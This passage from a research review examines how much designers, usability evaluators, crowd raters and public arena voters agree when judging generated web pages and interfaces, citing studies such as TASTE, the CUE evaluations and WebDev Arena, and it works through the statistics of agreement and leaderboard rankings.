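Designers also agreed little on a task that should leave less room for taste. Zhu and colleagues asked them to mark each image for hallucinations, meaning elements that differed from the request or were unrelated to it, as "none", "minor" or "major". Alpha was 0.141 in one panel and 0.165 in the other, slightly lower than for preferences. On more than half of the images, the disagreement was only between "none" and "minor", and the share of images that individual designers marked "major" ranged from 3% to 26%. Even when anyone can check for a fault by reading the request, agreement can still be low if raters have to decide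 for themselves how much of it counts.

### Color, layout and correct text

Designers agreed least about color in both of the studies that separated aspects of a design. In *AUV-Bench*, alpha ranged from 0.328 for color to 0.431 for layout. It was 0.402 for the fit between images and text, 0.399 for the consistency of buttons and other components, 0.366 for consistency of visual style, 0.346 for graphics, and 0.334 for both typography and the quality of the writing. These values are close together, and even the score for layout depended more on other things than on the page. The results therefore give little support to the idea that designers agree firmly about alignment and spacing and differ only over taste.

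The criteria in *TASTE* differ more. The table shows the mean tau between two designers.

| Aesthetic panel | Tau | Accuracy panel | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 0.159 | Overall preference | 0.163 |
| Mood and tone | 0.147 | Color matches the description | 0.144 |
| Visual hierarchy | 0.128 | Layout matches the description | 0.182 |
| Typographic craft | 0.119 | Text is present and correct | 0.224 |
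| Color harmony | 0.103 | | |

Typography appears in both columns. Agreement on whether the requested words were present and correctly spelled was nearly twice as high as agreement on whether the type was well chosen and well set. Hopkins and colleagues likewise found that designers agreed more about whether an output followed the request than about its visual appeal. Zhu and colleagues attribute their result to typography and layout having clearer rules than color or mood. That explanation fits the results from the accuracy panel but not those for typographic craft, which has plenty of rules and still ranked second to last in agreement.

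Small gaps in the table mean little. Even if the rankings were random, a mean over 80 requests would have a standard error of about 0.02, and the two panels were made up of different people who saw different requests. The difference between correct text and color harmony is too large to be explained by which requests were sampled, but the order within the aesthetic column could easily change if the study were repeated. The designers agreed slightly more about their overall preference than about any of its aesthetic parts, so asking a narrower question did not by itself increase agreement.

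For comparison, Zhu and colleagues applied the same calculation to three older datasets, repeatedly drawing four items and five people from each to match the structure of their own data. Mean tau was 0.144 for kinds of sushi, 0.216 for popular films and 0.302 for AI-generated images in a photographic style. Agreement about visual hierarchy, typographic craft and color harmony was lower than agreement about sushi, and only agreement about correct text was higher than agreement about films.

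The comparison with films isn't quite fair to designers. The four images in a *TASTE* comparison were attempts at the same request by four current generators, while the four films were chosen at random from the 100 most-rated titles. People may agree more about the films because the films differ more from one another. The images in a photographic style are a better match, since they were also made for a shared request, by the four best of nine generators. The raters of those images did agree more than the designers.

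### Closer designs, lower agreement

These studies are hard to compare, probably mainly because the range of design quality differs between them. Peng and colleagues paired screens that two strong models made from the same description. Wu and colleagues included generated screens because they expected more design defects and more variation in quality, and Deng and colleagues collected pages from hundreds of websites. All else being equal, designers should agree more in the last two studies, because larger differences in quality are easier to see.

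The Human Creativity Benchmark offers a partial test within a single study. Its evaluators worked through three phases: ideation (first directions), mockup (a developed version) and refinement (final corrections). Agreement fell after the first phase for landing pages but rose throughout for advertising images. Hopkins and colleagues attribute the fall to every model producing acceptable landing pages by the end, so that evaluators had only taste to judge by. They attribute the rise to evaluators paying more attention to faults that designers can check, such as poor typography. Their published scores suggest a simpler explanation for both trends. The middle column shows the gap between the best and worst models' mean scores for visual appeal.

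| Outputs and phase | Gap in visual appeal (scores from 1 to 5) | Kendall's W |
|---|---|---|
| Landing pages, ideation | 0.94 | 0.484 |
| Landing pages, mockup | 0.16 | 0.293 |
| Landing pages, refinement | 0.30 | 0.333 |
| Advertising images, ideation | 0.34 | 0.345 |
| Advertising images, mockup | 0.84 | 0.436 |
| Advertising images, refinement | 0.93 | 0.549 |

Evaluators agreed more where the models' means were farther apart. This is partly arithmetic, because disagreement among evaluators pulls every model's mean toward the middle and shrinks the gap. Six rows is also a small sample. But if the pattern holds, agreement on a fixed type of page will fall as page-writing models become closer in quality, even if designers judge the same way as before.

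The choice of statistic can hide agreement. Hopkins and colleagues also calculated alpha separately for each model. For landing pages in the ideation phase, the four values ran from −0.060 to 0.075, about the level expected by chance, although W for the same phase was 0.484. These results are compatible because W depends on whether evaluators put different models' pages in the same order, which was fairly easy when one model won 80% of its comparisons. Alpha for one model compares only that model's pages with each other. If those pages are all about equally good, alpha can be near zero even when evaluators have similar standards.

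The designers in these studies also answered different questions. *DesignPref* asked for personal preference, so a designer who dislikes dark themes could vote against them. *AUV-Bench* asked designers to score whether the palette was harmonious and the text legible, after showing them examples of a 2 and a 4. That preparation should raise agreement, as should the removal of seven designers who gave every page the same score. But scores from 1 to 5, unlike forced choices, also reflect how strict each designer is, which should lower agreement. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

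Finally, one person can substantially affect the average agreement in a panel of five, because each member belongs to four of the ten pairs being averaged. In the aesthetic panel of *TASTE*, the same designer was in the pair that disagreed most on all five criteria, so every figure in the aesthetic column might have been higher with a different designer in that person's place. In the accuracy panel, one designer was in the most divided pair on three of the four criteria. Zhu and colleagues advise against excluding such designers, and suggest giving them less weight in training or collecting a second round of judgments.

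## Do evaluators agree more about usability than about looks?

Usability is how easily people can do what they came to do with a product. Most of the evidence on whether specialists agree about it comes from lists of problems, and their lists for the same interface differ a great deal. Usability seems more factual than beauty, because visitors either find the checkout button or they don't, so specialists might be expected to agree about it more than designers agree about looks. If they did, usability would give benchmarks firmer labels.

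They compile these lists mainly in two ways. In heuristic evaluation, a specialist inspects the interface and compares it with general principles, such as keeping users informed of what the system is doing. In user testing, people attempt set tasks, often while thinking aloud, and an evaluator notes where they run into trouble. The usual measure of how far two lists match is their overlap, called any-2 agreement:

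overlap = problems on both lists / problems on either list

In *Is What You See What You Get?*, by Sauro, Atkins and colleagues, four researchers watched the same 16 videos of people looking for a flight on the United Airlines website. One reported 14 problems and another reported 17, with 10 in common, so their overlap was 10 / (14 + 17 − 10), or 48%. The average over all six pairs of researchers was 41%, and 18 of the 38 problems appeared on only one list. The researcher who had observed more than 10,000 sessions found the most problems and overlapped least with the others, so inexperience doesn't explain the disagreement.

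Researchers call this the evaluator effect. Hertzum and Jacobsen's *The evaluator effect* (2003, first published in 2001), the standard account, reviewed eleven studies. The average overlap between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65% across the studies. The effect appeared among novice and experienced evaluators, in simple and complex systems, and for cosmetic and severe problems. It appeared even in cognitive walkthroughs, a strict procedure in which the evaluator goes through a task step by step and asks whether a new user would know what to do.

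### Separate teams, one website

The best-known demonstrations are the Comparative Usability Evaluation (CUE) studies of Rolf Molich, a Danish consultant who invented heuristic evaluation with Jakob Nielsen. Ten took place between 1998 and 2018, according to the research company dscout. In the early studies, professional teams separately evaluated the same product using their usual methods, then met to compare results. In CUE-1, four teams found 162 problems in a calendar program, and only one was on all four lists.

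In CUE-4, 17 teams examined the booking site of the Hotel Pennsylvania in New York. Nine teams ran user tests and eight used heuristic evaluation, as Lauesen and Musgrove recount in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing* (2005). The teams reported 340 different issues. Only nine were reported by more than half of the teams. Another 205 were each reported by only one team, and 61 of those were rated serious or critical.

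Because the teams chose their own tasks and participants, they were partly looking at different things. Sauro collected 33 results in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* and found a median overlap of 27%. The median was 59% where evaluators had watched the same participants. Sauro and colleagues later added two results from CUE-9, in which evaluators watched the same videos of people pricing a move on the website of U-Haul, a truck rental company. The overlaps were only 30% and 31%. With these included, the studies where evaluators watched the same participants had a mean overlap of 48% and a median of roughly 40%, and it is the median that should be compared with the earlier 59%.

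The 40% agreement between specialists isn't comparable with the 62% raw agreement in *DesignPref*, so it doesn't show that specialists agree less about usability than designers do about looks. Raw agreement counts the cases in which both raters say no, and nobody can count the problems that both evaluators missed. Hertzum and Jacobsen considered using kappa and found that it wouldn't work for problem lists, according to MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*. In the United Airlines data, kappa depends heavily on how many problems all four researchers missed. The mean kappa between two researchers would be about 0.14, lower than the 0.248 in *DesignPref*, if the 38 reported problems were the only ones on the site, but about 0.43 if there were another 38 that all four missed.

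### Missed problems and real disputes

A low overlap also doesn't have to mean that evaluators contradict each other. An interface can have hundreds of problems, and each evaluator reports a sample of them. If two evaluators each notice a share p of the problems, independently and at random, their expected overlap is about

p / (2 − p)

which is 11% when each notices a fifth of the problems and 33% when each notices half. Two people who would accept every item on each other's lists could therefore overlap as little as the evaluators in many of these studies. Random lists of the same lengths as those in the United Airlines study, drawn from its 38 problems, would overlap by about 33%, not far below the observed 41%.

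CUE-9 offers some support for this reading. When 19 of its participants met in Atlanta to compare findings, 13 said that they had missed critical or serious problems that others in their group had caught. They were admitting an oversight rather than defending an opposite verdict. According to an article in A List Apart, a magazine for web designers, teams get different results because they often run their tests badly and put the right questions to the wrong people, or the reverse. That may explain part of the CUE-4 result, but not the differences between evaluators who watched the same videos.

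Some of the differences come from how people match the problems that evaluators report. To compute overlap, someone first has to decide whether "unclear difference between economy options" and a complaint about flight tiers are the same problem. Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novice evaluators run usability tests. The evaluators then matched the problems they had found, both alone and in teams, and ten independent experts matched them too. Overlap was about 40%, and the evaluator effect was of similar size whoever did the matching. But individuals, teams and experts fundamentally disagreed about which problems were the same, so two of these groups could report similar overlaps while matching different problems. Hornbæk and Frøkjær therefore do not assume that a correct matching exists.

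Other differences are real disputes about what counts as a problem. One of the researchers in the United Airlines study objected that the flight details were in a small box while an offer of travel insurance was displayed prominently. Sauro and colleagues suspect that the airline did this on purpose, because insurance is profitable. They removed this and other suggestions and observations before computing the overlap, which would otherwise have been about 36%. Participants in CUE-9 had a similar argument about items that U-Haul had already placed in the shopping cart. At least one objected on behalf of users, while others held that the client should set the goals of an evaluation, a disagreement that more careful observation would not settle.

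These distinctions matter when a benchmark uses a problem list as ground truth. Suppose it scored the longest list in the United Airlines study (26 problems) against the shortest (14). The two lists share eight problems, so the other 18 on the longest list would count as false alarms, even though Sauro and colleagues' combined list includes all of them. Combining several evaluators' lists reduces this error but doesn't remove it, because a problem's absence from the combined list is still weak evidence that the problem doesn't exist.

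### How bad is a problem?

Severity ratings avoid some of these difficulties, since evaluators who rate the same problem have both noticed it, but evaluators still disagree. In CUE-9, 35 professionals rated the severity of the problems they had found. A critical problem stopped users from completing a reasonable task or annoyed them considerably, and a minor one made them hesitate for a few seconds. Of the 107 problems that at least two people reported, 42 (39%) were rated critical or worse by one evaluator and minor by another. A single unusual evaluator could cause such a split, but 23 of the 65 problems with four or more reports (35%) had at least two evaluators on each side.

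The organizers tried to fix this by rewriting the scale after the first group of 19 had finished. The second group of 16 got fuller definitions and a new top category for problems that endanger lives or cause severe financial damage. Conflicts fell from 25% to 22% of problems by the stricter count but rose from 28% to 52% by the looser one. Two evaluators used the new category for the difficulty of choosing a truck size. Evaluators seem to bring their own thresholds to any scale, like the designers in *DesignPref* who differed over what counts as "much better". Some used the top of this scale to mark what they wanted fixed.

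Evaluators agree more about severe usability problems than about usability problems overall. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) had four evaluators analyze the same four videotaped test sessions. Only 20% of the 93 problems were found by all four evaluators, compared with 41% of the severe ones. 46% of all problems were found by only one evaluator, compared with 22% of the severe ones. Evaluators were thus more likely to catch severe problems, but more than half of these were still missed by at least one evaluator.

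### When a usable page is a pretty page

Asking for one usability score per page would avoid the trouble with lists, but such scores partly reflect how the page looks. In 1995, Masaaki Kurosu and Kaori Kashimura showed 252 people 26 layouts for a cash machine screen and asked them to rate each layout's beauty and ease of use. The two ratings correlated at 0.59. Ease-of-use ratings were much more weakly related to features that should have made the machine easier to operate.

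People who have only seen a screen have little besides its looks to judge it by, so a stronger test is whether looks still affect usability ratings after people have used it. Noam Tractinsky, Adi Katz and Dror Ikar ran that test in 2000 with a simulated cash machine, varying both its looks and how well it worked. After people had used it, its looks affected their ratings of its usability, but the real differences in usability did not. The title of their paper, *What is beautiful is usable*, became the slogan of what researchers now call the aesthetic-usability effect.

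Later experiments did not always find it. In 2012, Alexandre Tuch and colleagues had 80 people look for items in one of four versions of an online shop, which was either attractive or ugly and either easy or hard to use. Looks had no effect on the usability ratings. Instead, people who had struggled with the shop afterward rated it as less attractive. Tuch and colleagues attribute the reversal to their strong manipulation of usability and suggest that frustration spoiled people's view of the shop's appearance. This fits with the earlier results if looks fill the gap when people know little about how well a page works, and lose influence once the page gives them serious trouble. A rater who glances at two generated pages for nine seconds is in the first position. (How much a live page changes the verdict is a separate question.)

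Ratings of usability and visual appeal are also closely linked for generated interfaces. The professionals in the Human Creativity Benchmark also scored usability, meaning how well an output would function in professional use, which is broader than ease of use. Hopkins and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less about usability than about adherence to the request, but more than about visual appeal. But by the refinement phase, usability and visual appeal scores had a correlation of 0.818, so they provided largely the same information. In the ideation phase, ranking the four models by average score gave the same order for usability as for visual appeal, both for landing pages and for desktop apps.

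That doesn't prove that good looks raised the usability scores. Unreadable text makes a page both uglier and harder to use, and a model that writes good layouts may do well on both counts. The procedure may also have linked the scores, because evaluators compared all four outputs and saw the resulting ranking before they scored any. The benchmark also found that, in the refinement phase, outputs with a 5 for usability finished in the top two 84% of the time, compared with 10% of those with a 1. The cause is unclear here too, since usability may have decided the ranking, or evaluators may have given high scores to outputs they already preferred.

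### Measuring what people do

Labels can come from users' behavior instead of evaluators' opinions. A study can record whether people complete a task, how long they take and how many errors they make. An A/B test shows two versions of a working site to random groups of visitors and compares an outcome such as purchases.

Behavioral measurements can vary as much as opinions if each team chooses its own method. In CUE-8, reported in *Rent a Car in Just 0, 60, 240 or 1,217 Seconds?* (Molich, Chattratichart and colleagues, 2010), 15 professional teams measured the same five tasks on the car rental site Budget.com. For the first task, renting a car in Boston, the teams reported typical times from 108 to 451 seconds and success rates from 21% to 98%. Small samples don't explain the extremes in time, because the 95% confidence intervals of the fastest result (63 to 154 seconds) and the slowest (328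 to 574 seconds) don't overlap.

The teams' methods differed in almost every way. Some counted the time of people who failed, and some asked participants to think aloud. Most reported a mean, but three reported a median. The two lowest success rates came from teams that let participants judge their own success. Molich and colleagues stress that CUE-8 was not a scientific experiment, and note that teams with similar approaches often got similar results. This is fairly reassuring for a benchmark, which compares pages with one another and can measure them all the same way.

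Sample size is a harder obstacle. One CUE-8 team timed nine people and got a mean of 133 seconds with a confidence interval from 103 to 163, which implies a standard deviation of about 46 seconds. With that much variation, a study would need roughly 190 people per page to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in time at the usual 5% significance level. For the 400 screens in *DesignPref*, that comes to 76,000 sessions, compared with the 12,000 votes its designers cast. Detecting changes in rare outcomes takes far more people. If 5% of visitors buy something, detecting a rise to 5.5% with the same confidence takes about 31,000 visitors for each version. Few generated pages will get that much traffic, and if a test is stopped early, the apparent winner may be due to chance.

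Even a precise behavioral label measures only one outcome. Several CUE-8 teams reported that participants cared less about speed than about getting the right car at the right price, so the page with the shortest time was not necessarily the one that served them best. Revenue can also differ from what serves users. A page that adds extras to the cart in advance could win an A/B test on revenue because some buyers don't notice them, but an evaluator who takes the user's side would list the same feature as a fault. And if two bakery pages sell equally well, the test doesn't show which one looks better.

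## Do designers and crowd raters prefer the same designs?

Crowd raters are people recruited online without regard to design training, and they usually cost much less than designers. Whether a benchmark can use them instead depends on how well raters agree within each group, whether the two groups prefer the same designs on average, and whether guidance can bring crowd raters closer to designers. Raters can agree strongly within each group while the groups disagree with each other. For example, if nine in ten designers prefer one bakery page and nine in ten crowd raters prefer the other, the two groups' majority labels are opposite.

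### Agreement within each group

*I Know It When I See It* (Tanner and Landay, 2019) is the closest comparison for websites. It recruited 52 people with at least two years of professional design work and 53 who had never worked as designers. Each participant saw 64 sites from Reinecke and Gajos's collection for half a second each and rated them from 1 to 9. Participants also chose the more appealing site in each of 62 pairs made from other sites in the collection. Designers chose the site with the higher average rating 81.2% of the time, and novices did so 76.5% of the time.

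| Difference in average rating | Designers correct | Novices correct |
|---|---|---|
| About 0 | 56.6% | 54.2% |
| 0.5 | 63.4% | 62.8% |
| 1 | 79.9% | 73.0% |
| 1.5 | 88.9% | 82.8% |
| 2 | 94.6% | 87.6% |
| 3 | 99.0% | 93.9% |
| 4 or more | 100% | 100% |

Expertise helped most when two sites were one to three points apart. Designers were hardly better than novices when the gap was half a point, and nobody needed training when it was four points.

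These percentages also give a lower limit on agreement within each group. If a share p of a group picks the higher-rated site, two of its members agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaging this across the gaps, weighted by the number of choices at each, gives at least 74% for two designers and at least 68% for two novices. The novices' agreement could be further above its limit if they share tastes that the average ratings don't capture. Both limits are higher than the 62% in *DesignPref*, probably because Tanner and Landay drew sites from the whole range of popularity, while *DesignPref* paired screens made for the same request.

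Designers agreed less in *Visual Font Pairing* (2018), a graphic design study in which about 150 ordinary users and ten designers judged about 500 comparisons between font combinations. At least 11 users and three designers voted on each comparison. The designers were unanimous on about 43% of them. In a two-to-one split, one of the three pairs of voters still agrees, so raw agreement was about 62% (0.43 + 0.57 / 3), the same as in *DesignPref*. Both groups' votes differed clearly from chance, but that doesn't show that users and designers liked the same fonts.

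### Do the averages match?

Tanner and Landay conclude that novices recognize good design almost as well as experts. However, they measured both groups' accuracy against average ratings that combined 3,392 ratings from novices with 3,328 from designers. This compares each group partly with its own ratings, so the result can't show how closely the two groups' preferences match.

Tanner and Landay first tried Reinecke and Gajos's older averages as the standard, and both groups were less accurate when judged against them. The old and new averages correlated at 0.74, so they would put two random sites in the same order about 77% of the time. Tanner and Landay suggest that the four years between the studies and the larger share of designers explain part of the difference.

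Some of it is also noise. If two groups' tastes correlate at ρ, the expected correlation between their panels' averages is

r = ρ × √(reliability of panel 1 × reliability of panel 2)

Each site's new average comes from about 20 ratings. If those raters agreed no better than the VisAWI volunteers, the correlation (r) could not exceed about 0.85, even if both groups had identical tastes. With only ten raters in each group, the limit would be about 0.58. Small studies can therefore make designers and lay viewers look more different than they are.

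*Electrophysiological correlates of aesthetic processing of webpages* compared ten designers and design students with ten laypeople, matched for education, who judged each of 150 web pages "aesthetic" or "unaesthetic". The researchers had chosen 75 attractive and 75 unattractive pages using ratings from another 136 people. Both groups called the unattractive pages "aesthetic" about 13% of the time, but laypeople called the attractive pages "aesthetic" 61% of the time, compared with 47% for designers.

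Overall, laypeople matched the earlier ratings in 74% of their judgments and designers in 67%. In Tanner and Landay's study, where designers had supplied half the ratings, designers matched better. Both results would make sense if people agree more with ratings that their own group helped to set, although ten people per group is too few to be sure. The designers may also have been stricter, which would change how many pages they called aesthetic but not necessarily which of two pages they preferred.

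Users are sometimes stricter than designers. Koutsabasis and Istikopoulou (2013), in *Perceived Website Aesthetics by Users and Designers*, asked 111 users and the design team behind two websites to rate the sites' aesthetic attributes. The groups had similar views on whether many of the attributes were present, but users gave significantly lower scores on most of them. The designers were rating their own work, which probably explains at least some of the gap.

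Jung and colleagues write that expert taste correlates "only moderately" with what lay users like. They give no figure, and they cite a 2003 paper that they describe elsewhere as a source of rule-based scores for symmetry, balance and rhythm. The claim may well be right, but this is weak support for it.

Research on photographs helps explain why the groups might differ. In *KonIQ-10k* (2019), a database of image-quality ratings, the crowd's scores could not be distinguished from those of professional photographers on about three quarters of the images compared. Some of the remaining disagreement was about blur, which crowd workers treated as a serious fault and photographers as an artistic effect. More raters would not have resolved this, since both groups saw the blur but interpreted it differently.

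### Experts in research on creativity

Psychologists who study creativity have argued about expert judges for decades. Their standard method is the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile set out in 1982. People who know the field, such as poets judging poems, rate the works independently, using their own sense of what is creative. Cseh and Jeffries note the technique's reputation as a "gold standard" in their critical review, *A scattered CAT*. Jung and colleagues cite Amabile's work to justify using experts for *UI-Bench*.

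In a direct test of the method, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) had ten experts and 106 nonexperts rate 205 poems (*A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*). The nonexperts agreed little with one another, and their ratings did not match the experts'. The gap between designers and novices in Tanner and Landay's study was much smaller. This may be because most people look at websites every day but few read much poetry. Tanner and Landay likewise suggest that constant exposure to design teaches people to judge it.

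It is harder to tell whether creativity experts agree with one another more than designers do, because studies of creativity experts often report the reliability of the panel's average rating rather than agreement between individual raters. By that measure, the 20 designers in *DesignPref* would score about 0.87, which a creativity researcher could describe as strong agreement.

Amabile's definition also limits what these results can prove about design. She counts a work as creative to the extent that appropriate observers, meaning people familiar with the field, independently agree that it is. Nonexperts who disagree are then wrong by definition. That may be acceptable for creativity, but it can't settle whether designers' preferences are the right standard for pages that other people will use, because it assumes that they are.

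### Can guidance make a crowd judge like designers?

Some researchers have looked for judges who cost less than experts but know more than novices. Kaufman and Baer (2012) review the evidence in *Beyond New and Appropriate* and conclude that novices may be poor judges of creativity, but "quasi-experts", who have some knowledge of a field, may be a workable compromise.

Another approach is to show nonexperts examples first. In *Note on Consensual Assessment Technique in Creativity Research*, five artists and five psychologists rated drawings by 200 students. The psychologists had first looked at 16 drawings from an earlier study. A statistical analysis found a single common factor behind all the ratings, which suggests that the two groups were judging much the same quality. But the comparison did not include psychologists who had seen no examples, so the examples may not be why the groups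 agreed.

Researchers can also screen raters. *KonIQ-10k* describes an earlier image-quality experiment in which the ICC rose from 0.37 to 0.50 when raters had to answer 70% of test questions correctly. Screening works well for faults with a right answer, but for matters of taste it may only select people who agree with whoever wrote the test.

Most work on guiding design crowds has dealt with critique instead of votes. CrowdCrit, which Kurt Luther and colleagues introduced in 2014, collects and combines nonexpert online workers' comments on a design. Workers choose from prepared statements based on design principles and mark the part of the design each one concerns. Reviewing this work, Tanner and Landay report that experts judged the feedback nearly as good as critique from a designer's peers. They also cite a 2016 study by Alvin Yuan and colleagues, in which nonexperts who used a rubric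 gave feedback "rated nearly as valuable as expert feedback".

A crowd guided by design principles may give useful feedback but still choose a different winner than designers would. A worker can correctly point out that one bakery page has cramped text and the other has a dull photograph, and a designer may find both comments useful. But to pick a winner, the worker must also decide which fault matters more, and a list of principles doesn't settle that.

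Adding raters is a simpler remedy, and it works if novices differ from designers mainly in being less consistent. At a one-point gap, a single novice in Tanner and Landay's study was correct 73% of the time and a single designer 80%. If 73% of novices were correct on every such pair, a majority of three would be correct about 82% of the time. But if novices share a preference that designers don't, adding more of them will only measure that preference more precisely.

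### AI-generated pages

No published study appears to have shown the same AI-generated pages to designers and a lay crowd and reported how closely their preferences match. The closest evidence is indirect. Experts who re-judged pairs from a public arena matched the original votes 53% of the time, but arena voters choose to take part and may include designers. Zhu and colleagues found that automatic scorers trained on public preferences for images match the majority of designers in *TASTE* less than 55% of the time, but that figure includes the scorers' own errors.

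Even two groups of specialists can disagree about generated pages. *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of 21 designers at a large technology company with those of six researchers in human–computer interaction. When the designers had only picked the better of two generated pages, the researchers made the same choice 49.2% of the time, no better than chance. If these pairs made up a quarter of the study's 695 ratings, the margin of error is about seven points either way. Agreement rose to 76.1% when one page was a designer's own revision of the other. The team had kept only the eight best of every 32 generated pages, as scored by a model, so few pairs had an obviously worse page. If designers and a crowd also agreed half the time on such pairs, that alone would not show that lay people have different taste.

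### Who counts as an expert?

Studies define "expert" very differently. *Ask Me or Tell Me?* (2021), an experiment on crowd feedback for flyers, required each expert juror to have a degree in a field related to graphic design, two years of professional work, or experience teaching one graphic design course. In *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026), university courses alone could qualify a rater as having a design background. The raters in the 2026 study had an alpha of 0.308 on the pairs that several of them judged, slightly above the 0.248 in *DesignPref*. The two studies used different designs, so this doesn't mean that less experienced raters agree more.

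Expert panels also vary in profession and country. In *UI-Bench*, only 65.5% of the 194 "experts" described themselves as designers, and the others included web developers and researchers. Jung and colleagues also warn that their mostly English-speaking panel may reflect the tastes of particular cultures. The ten designers in *TASTE* worked in eight countries, including the United States and Jordan. That should make them more representative of designers in general but may also lower their agreement, given how much lay preferences for color and complexity varied by country in Reinecke and Gajos's data. If panels like these disagree with a crowd, nationality or profession could explain the difference as easily as design training.

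### Whose taste should count?

The argument for using designers as judges is that they apply professional standards and notice faults that others miss, including some that affect users who are not on the panel. For example, a young crowd rater with good eyesight may not mind pale gray text that a designer knows many visitors will struggle to read. The designer's vote may then predict users' experience better than the votes of a few users would.

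The opposing argument is that most pages are made for people who aren't designers. *GUIComp* (2020) takes this position. It describes a tool that gives people feedback as they design app screens. The tool was meant to help them make designs that general users would accept, so the evaluation relied on online workers as typical users of mobile apps. Jung and colleagues, who chose experts, concede that brand familiarity or novelty can influence consumers more than subtle typographic refinements. A designer who rejects a page over such details may be applying a standard that makes no difference to visitors.

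*UICrit* (2024) found almost no correlation between its designers' ratings of app screens and users' ratings of the apps in the Google Play store. The correlations were 0.007 for aesthetics, 0.022 for usability and 0.023 for overall design quality. This is poor evidence that users don't care about design, because store ratings also reflect speed, advertising, price and customer service, and a few screens are only a small part of an app.

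The two sides disagree mainly about whether the faults designers notice harm users. Votes from either group can't settle this, but an experiment could, by correcting one such fault and measuring whether visitors read faster or make fewer errors. Crowd ratings may also fail to capture the audience's taste, because online workers may not resemble the people a particular page is for, and their instructions can lead them to apply professional standards. *GUIComp* asked 26 workers for an overall score, but gave another 21 a rubric that included balance, alignment and color unity, so the second group, though lay people, judged by designers' criteria.

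## What do votes in public arenas for generated websites measure?

In a public arena, a visitor describes a website, anonymous models each build a version, and the visitor picks a winner. This avoids one weakness of hired panels, whose members judge pages that someone else asked for. But arena votes are hard to use as labels for design quality, because visitors can vote for any reason and seldom judge the same two pages as anyone else.

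### From a request to a vote

WebDev Arena opened in December 2024. Its operator, then called LMArena and now Arena, already ran Chatbot Arena, where people compare written answers. A successor, Code Arena, launched in November 2025 (InfoQ, 2025). Models there build an app in several steps by creating and editing files. Arena started a new leaderboard without the old votes, because people had cast them under different conditions. The website ranking is now called Code Arena: WebDev.

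The visitor types a request, such as a markdown editor with a dark mode, and two models produce results, shown as Option A and Option B. The visitor can use both live pages, read the code and ask for further changes. Arena (2026) shows the voting buttons only after the visitor has previewed both results. The models' names appear after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count toward the ranking.

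WebDev Arena allowed four answers. LMArena's *WebDev Arena*, a report from early 2025, gives their shares:

| Answer | WebDev Arena | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 36.6% | 34% |
| B is better | 37% | 34% |
| Tie | 7.8% | 16% |
| Both are bad | 18% | 16% |

The company concluded that web apps are much easier to tell apart than written answers. The low share of ties suggests that voters usually had a preference, but it doesn't show that different voters would agree, since two people can confidently choose opposite pages.

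Arena's (2026) web leaderboard dated December 4 lists 218,358 votes on 165 models. It is labeled "HTML" and probably covers only some of the votes, because Arena (2026) had already counted 391,241 overall by June 19.

Design Arena collects several votes from each request. According to its *Methodology*, the site sends a visitor's prompt to four randomly chosen models. The visitor compares design A with B and C with D, then the two winners with each other and the two losers with each other. That leaves two designs with one win and one loss each, so the fifth and last comparison, the "tie breaker", presumably decides second place. The *Methodology* describes only choices between two designs and mentions no "tie" answer.

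Each of the five choices counts as one vote, with equal weight. But all five come from one person comparing the same four designs for one request, so they carry less information than votes from five separate visitors. In some sessions, the voter will already have compared the two designs in the tie breaker. If the site collects a new vote in those cases, it has rare data on how often people give the same answer twice, although the methodology doesn't include that figure.

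### Stable rankings from uncertain votes

Both sites turn votes into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model. Here the strengths belong to the AI models, not to individual pages. Design Arena multiplies the base-10 logarithm of each strength by 400, which gives the scale that chess players know as Elo. On that scale, a model that wins a share p of its votes against another leads it by

D = 400 × log₁₀[p / (1 − p)]

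A model that wins 55% of votes is therefore about 35 points ahead. One vote between the two models is close to a coin toss, but the average of many is not. After 1,000 votes, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031

or about 3 percentage points either way. The lead then lies between about 13 and 57 points. It could be small or substantial, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

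Arena's intervals are close to this calculation. In its February table (Arena, 2026), the four models with roughly 1,000 votes had margins of 20 to 22 points, and a model with 16,009 votes had a margin of 8. Arena also gives each model a "rank spread", the best and worst rank that the intervals allow. Two models in the table had the same score, 1,449. The one with 16,009 votes had a rank spread of 6th to 10th, and the one with 1,643 votes had a spread of 4th to 11th.

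Design Arena requires fewer votes. It labels models as preliminary until they reach about 200 comparisons, and its main charts leave out models with fewer than 50. For two evenly matched models, the margin of error on the win rate is about 7 percentage points after 200 votes, or 48 rating points, and about twice that after 50 votes.

Differences at the top of a leaderboard can be much smaller than the ranks suggest. On December 4, GPT-6.2 Astra led Arena's web ranking with 1,854 points, 18 more than GPT-6.2 Sol. The rating formula predicts that Astra would win 52.6% of votes between the two. Counting only those votes, it would take about 1,400 for the 95% interval to exclude an even split. The 15th model was 161 points behind Astra and would still be predicted to win 28% of votes against it.

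The ranking of models can also stay mostly the same when many votes are removed. Arena found that a large share of the early WebDev Arena votes came from sample prompts on the main screen. Removing repeated prompts cut the data from 103,096 votes to 61,473, but only a few models changed places. The order of neighboring models is less stable, since if one leads another by 510 votes to 490, ten of its voters switching sides would erase the lead.

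### One vote per pair

A model's win rate, however precise, does not measure how much voters agree on a particular pair of pages. The table shows three ways a model could win 55% of votes against a rival.

| How the pairs divide voters | Share of votes won | Two voters agree on a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair splits 55–45 in the model's favor | 55% | 50.5% |
| Every pair splits 75–25, with 60% of pairs in the model's favor | 55% | 62.5% |
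| Every pair is unanimous, with 55% of pairs in the model's favor | 55% | 100% |

If each pair gets one vote, the three cases produce the same data. Even a million such votes would only estimate the 55% very precisely, without showing which row is correct. The difference matters a lot for a benchmark, because every vote in the bottom row is a dependable label for its pair, while a label in the top row is wrong about the majority's preference 45% of the time.

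Agreement in the middle row is nearly the same as among the designers in *DesignPref*, but that doesn't show that the row describes arena voters correctly. Experts who later judged the same pairs agreed with the arena votes 53% of the time, which is a reason to doubt the bottom row, though the experts may also have applied different standards.

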